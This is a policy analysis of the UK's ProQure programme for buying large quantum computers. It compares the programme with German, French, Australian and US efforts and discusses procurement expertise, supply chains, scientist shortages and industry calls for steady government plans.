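Germany has the strongest claim to have bought quantum computers before they existed. In 2022 it contracted Universal Quantum to deliver a specified machine at an agreed price. But the machines in its programme are prototypes and much smaller than those the UK wants.

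France is the closest rival on size. Its defence procurement agency signed agreements with five start-ups under the PROQCIMA programme in March 2024, two years before the UK's announcement. Unlike the UK, France set targets for the number of logical qubits. But PROQCIMA mainly pays companies to develop machines, and France did not announce a separate budget for buying large finished machines.

Australia committed more money than either to a single large machine, which PsiQuantum originally planned to have running by the end of 2027. The governments invested in the company rather than just ordering a computer, so they could profit from their shares even if other customers used most of the machine's time.

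The American programme, run by the defence research agency DARPA, most closely resembles ProQure's first phase. Companies receive up to $1 million to describe a design, up to $15 million to produce a detailed research plan and up to $300 million to have experts test whether the design can work. Quantum Motion, one of the ProQure winners, has also taken part. The US government has since gone further by investing in the shares of quantum computing companies. The Quantum Insider reports that the British white paper cited this investment as a model to match.

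The UK's claim holds only in a narrow sense. Among these five countries, the UK seems to be the first to announce a budget specifically for buying finished large quantum computers. It was not the first to sign contracts for quantum computers that did not yet exist, or to commit public money to a large one.

### The government as a customer

Vallance told peers that procurement "is what will keep these companies here", according to Parallel Parliament. He added that for about 60 years Britain had done badly at keeping new technology companies. Universal Quantum's German contract supports his argument in that the company opened an office in Germany, but it kept its British base. A British order may likewise bring a subsidiary rather than a headquarters.

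Mökander and colleagues proposed a stricter version of ProQure four months before the announcement. They wanted the government to set aside £200 million for two or three large competitions, open only to companies based in the UK, and to consider advance market commitments. With two or three winners, each could have received £70 million to £100 million quickly. ProQure has a larger total budget but divides the first £140 million among eleven companies and leaves the biggest decisions until later.

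Other companies want the government to buy different things. Chandran-Ramesh argued that public orders would help makers of quantum sensors more than makers of computers, because sensors are closer to use but their smaller markets put off venture investors. In the white paper by the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Quantum Technologies, the hardware company QFX warned against competing to build the largest computers and preferred sensing, timing and parts for networks. Lumino Technologies, which works on quantum communications, also thought the focus on computing was a mistake.

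Each company was recommending its own part of the industry, but QFX's warning deserves attention. A British company could profit from the winning computer without building it, by supplying lasers, control systems or software for several competing designs. Its success would then depend less on which type of qubit wins.

The government also needs people who can judge what it is buying. Mökander and colleagues recommended that each relevant department have a procurement specialist with technical expertise, on a salary competitive with industry. In August 2026 the government instead advertised for a deputy head of the Office for Quantum, its quantum policy team, on £69,675 a year. *'Absurd': Government seeks quantum tech chief* (Koopman, 2026) quotes the advert as saying "You do not need a background in quantum to apply".

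The successful candidate could oversee the national programme, help shape the purchase of large computers and decide where money for facilities should go. Even experience in science, technology or industrial policy was desirable rather than required. Ameer Kotecha, a former diplomat who runs the Centre for Government Reform, called this "absurd" and asked how a non-specialist could deal with world-leading physicists. Tech Monitor reported that an earlier advert for the head of the office had expected experience in quantum computing.

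Kotecha overstated the role when he described it as "the person in charge of purchasing quantum computers". The post is for a deputy who would help shape the purchase, and the NQCC's scientists will test the machines. As Koopman noted, the advert asked for commercial awareness and the ability to assess complicated scientific evidence. A good negotiator with sound technical advice could do the job better than a physicist who has never managed a large contract.

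The criticism is stronger when limited to the team's technical expertise. Officials will have to decide which test results matter and how far to believe companies' plans. Someone on the team making those decisions needs to understand the technology well enough to challenge both the companies and the NQCC. The deputy does not have to be that person, but the salary will make it hard to recruit someone with that knowledge from industry.

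### Suppliers, staff and steady plans

Large quantum computers also need specialised parts. *Quantum reap* lists a shortage of British laser and photonics suppliers, a reliance on foreign refrigerators and little capacity to package quantum chips. Mökander and colleagues counted 513 companies in the UK's wider quantum supply chain, against 1,128 in Germany, 689 in Canada and 658 in France. These gaps affect the jobs projection, which relies on jobs at suppliers, because an order for a German laser supports workers in Germany.

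Jones told MPs that no country could economically make everything itself, and recommended having more than one friendly supplier for each important part. He thought Britain's strengths in photonics and cryogenics could help it bargain with allies. Legh-Smith said nobody had yet properly studied which parts of the supply chain Britain needed to control. Such a study would cost very little, and without it ministers cannot know which foreign purchases or takeovers to worry about.

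The white paper's contributors also worried about the supply of scientists. More than a quarter of the heads of British university physics departments feared their departments might close within two years, according to a poll cited by The Quantum Insider. The contributors complained of short research contracts, high visa fees and slow security clearance for foreign researchers. Wade told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that these delays kept research groups from hiring fast enough to compete. Cheaper visas and faster clearance would help within months, much sooner than training new physicists, which takes about ten years.

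Companies also need to know what the government will do next. In December 2025, Legh-Smith told MPs that the industry had gone about a year and a half without seeing the government's plans, which made it harder to raise money. The March package addressed much of that complaint. But Peter Knight, who chairs the national programme's advisory board, was still calling for continuity of support in September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *UK Must Help Quantum Firms Turn Scientific Strengths Into Commercial Growth* (2026). By then the ministers who had announced the package had left, and companies were still waiting for the first ProQure contracts.
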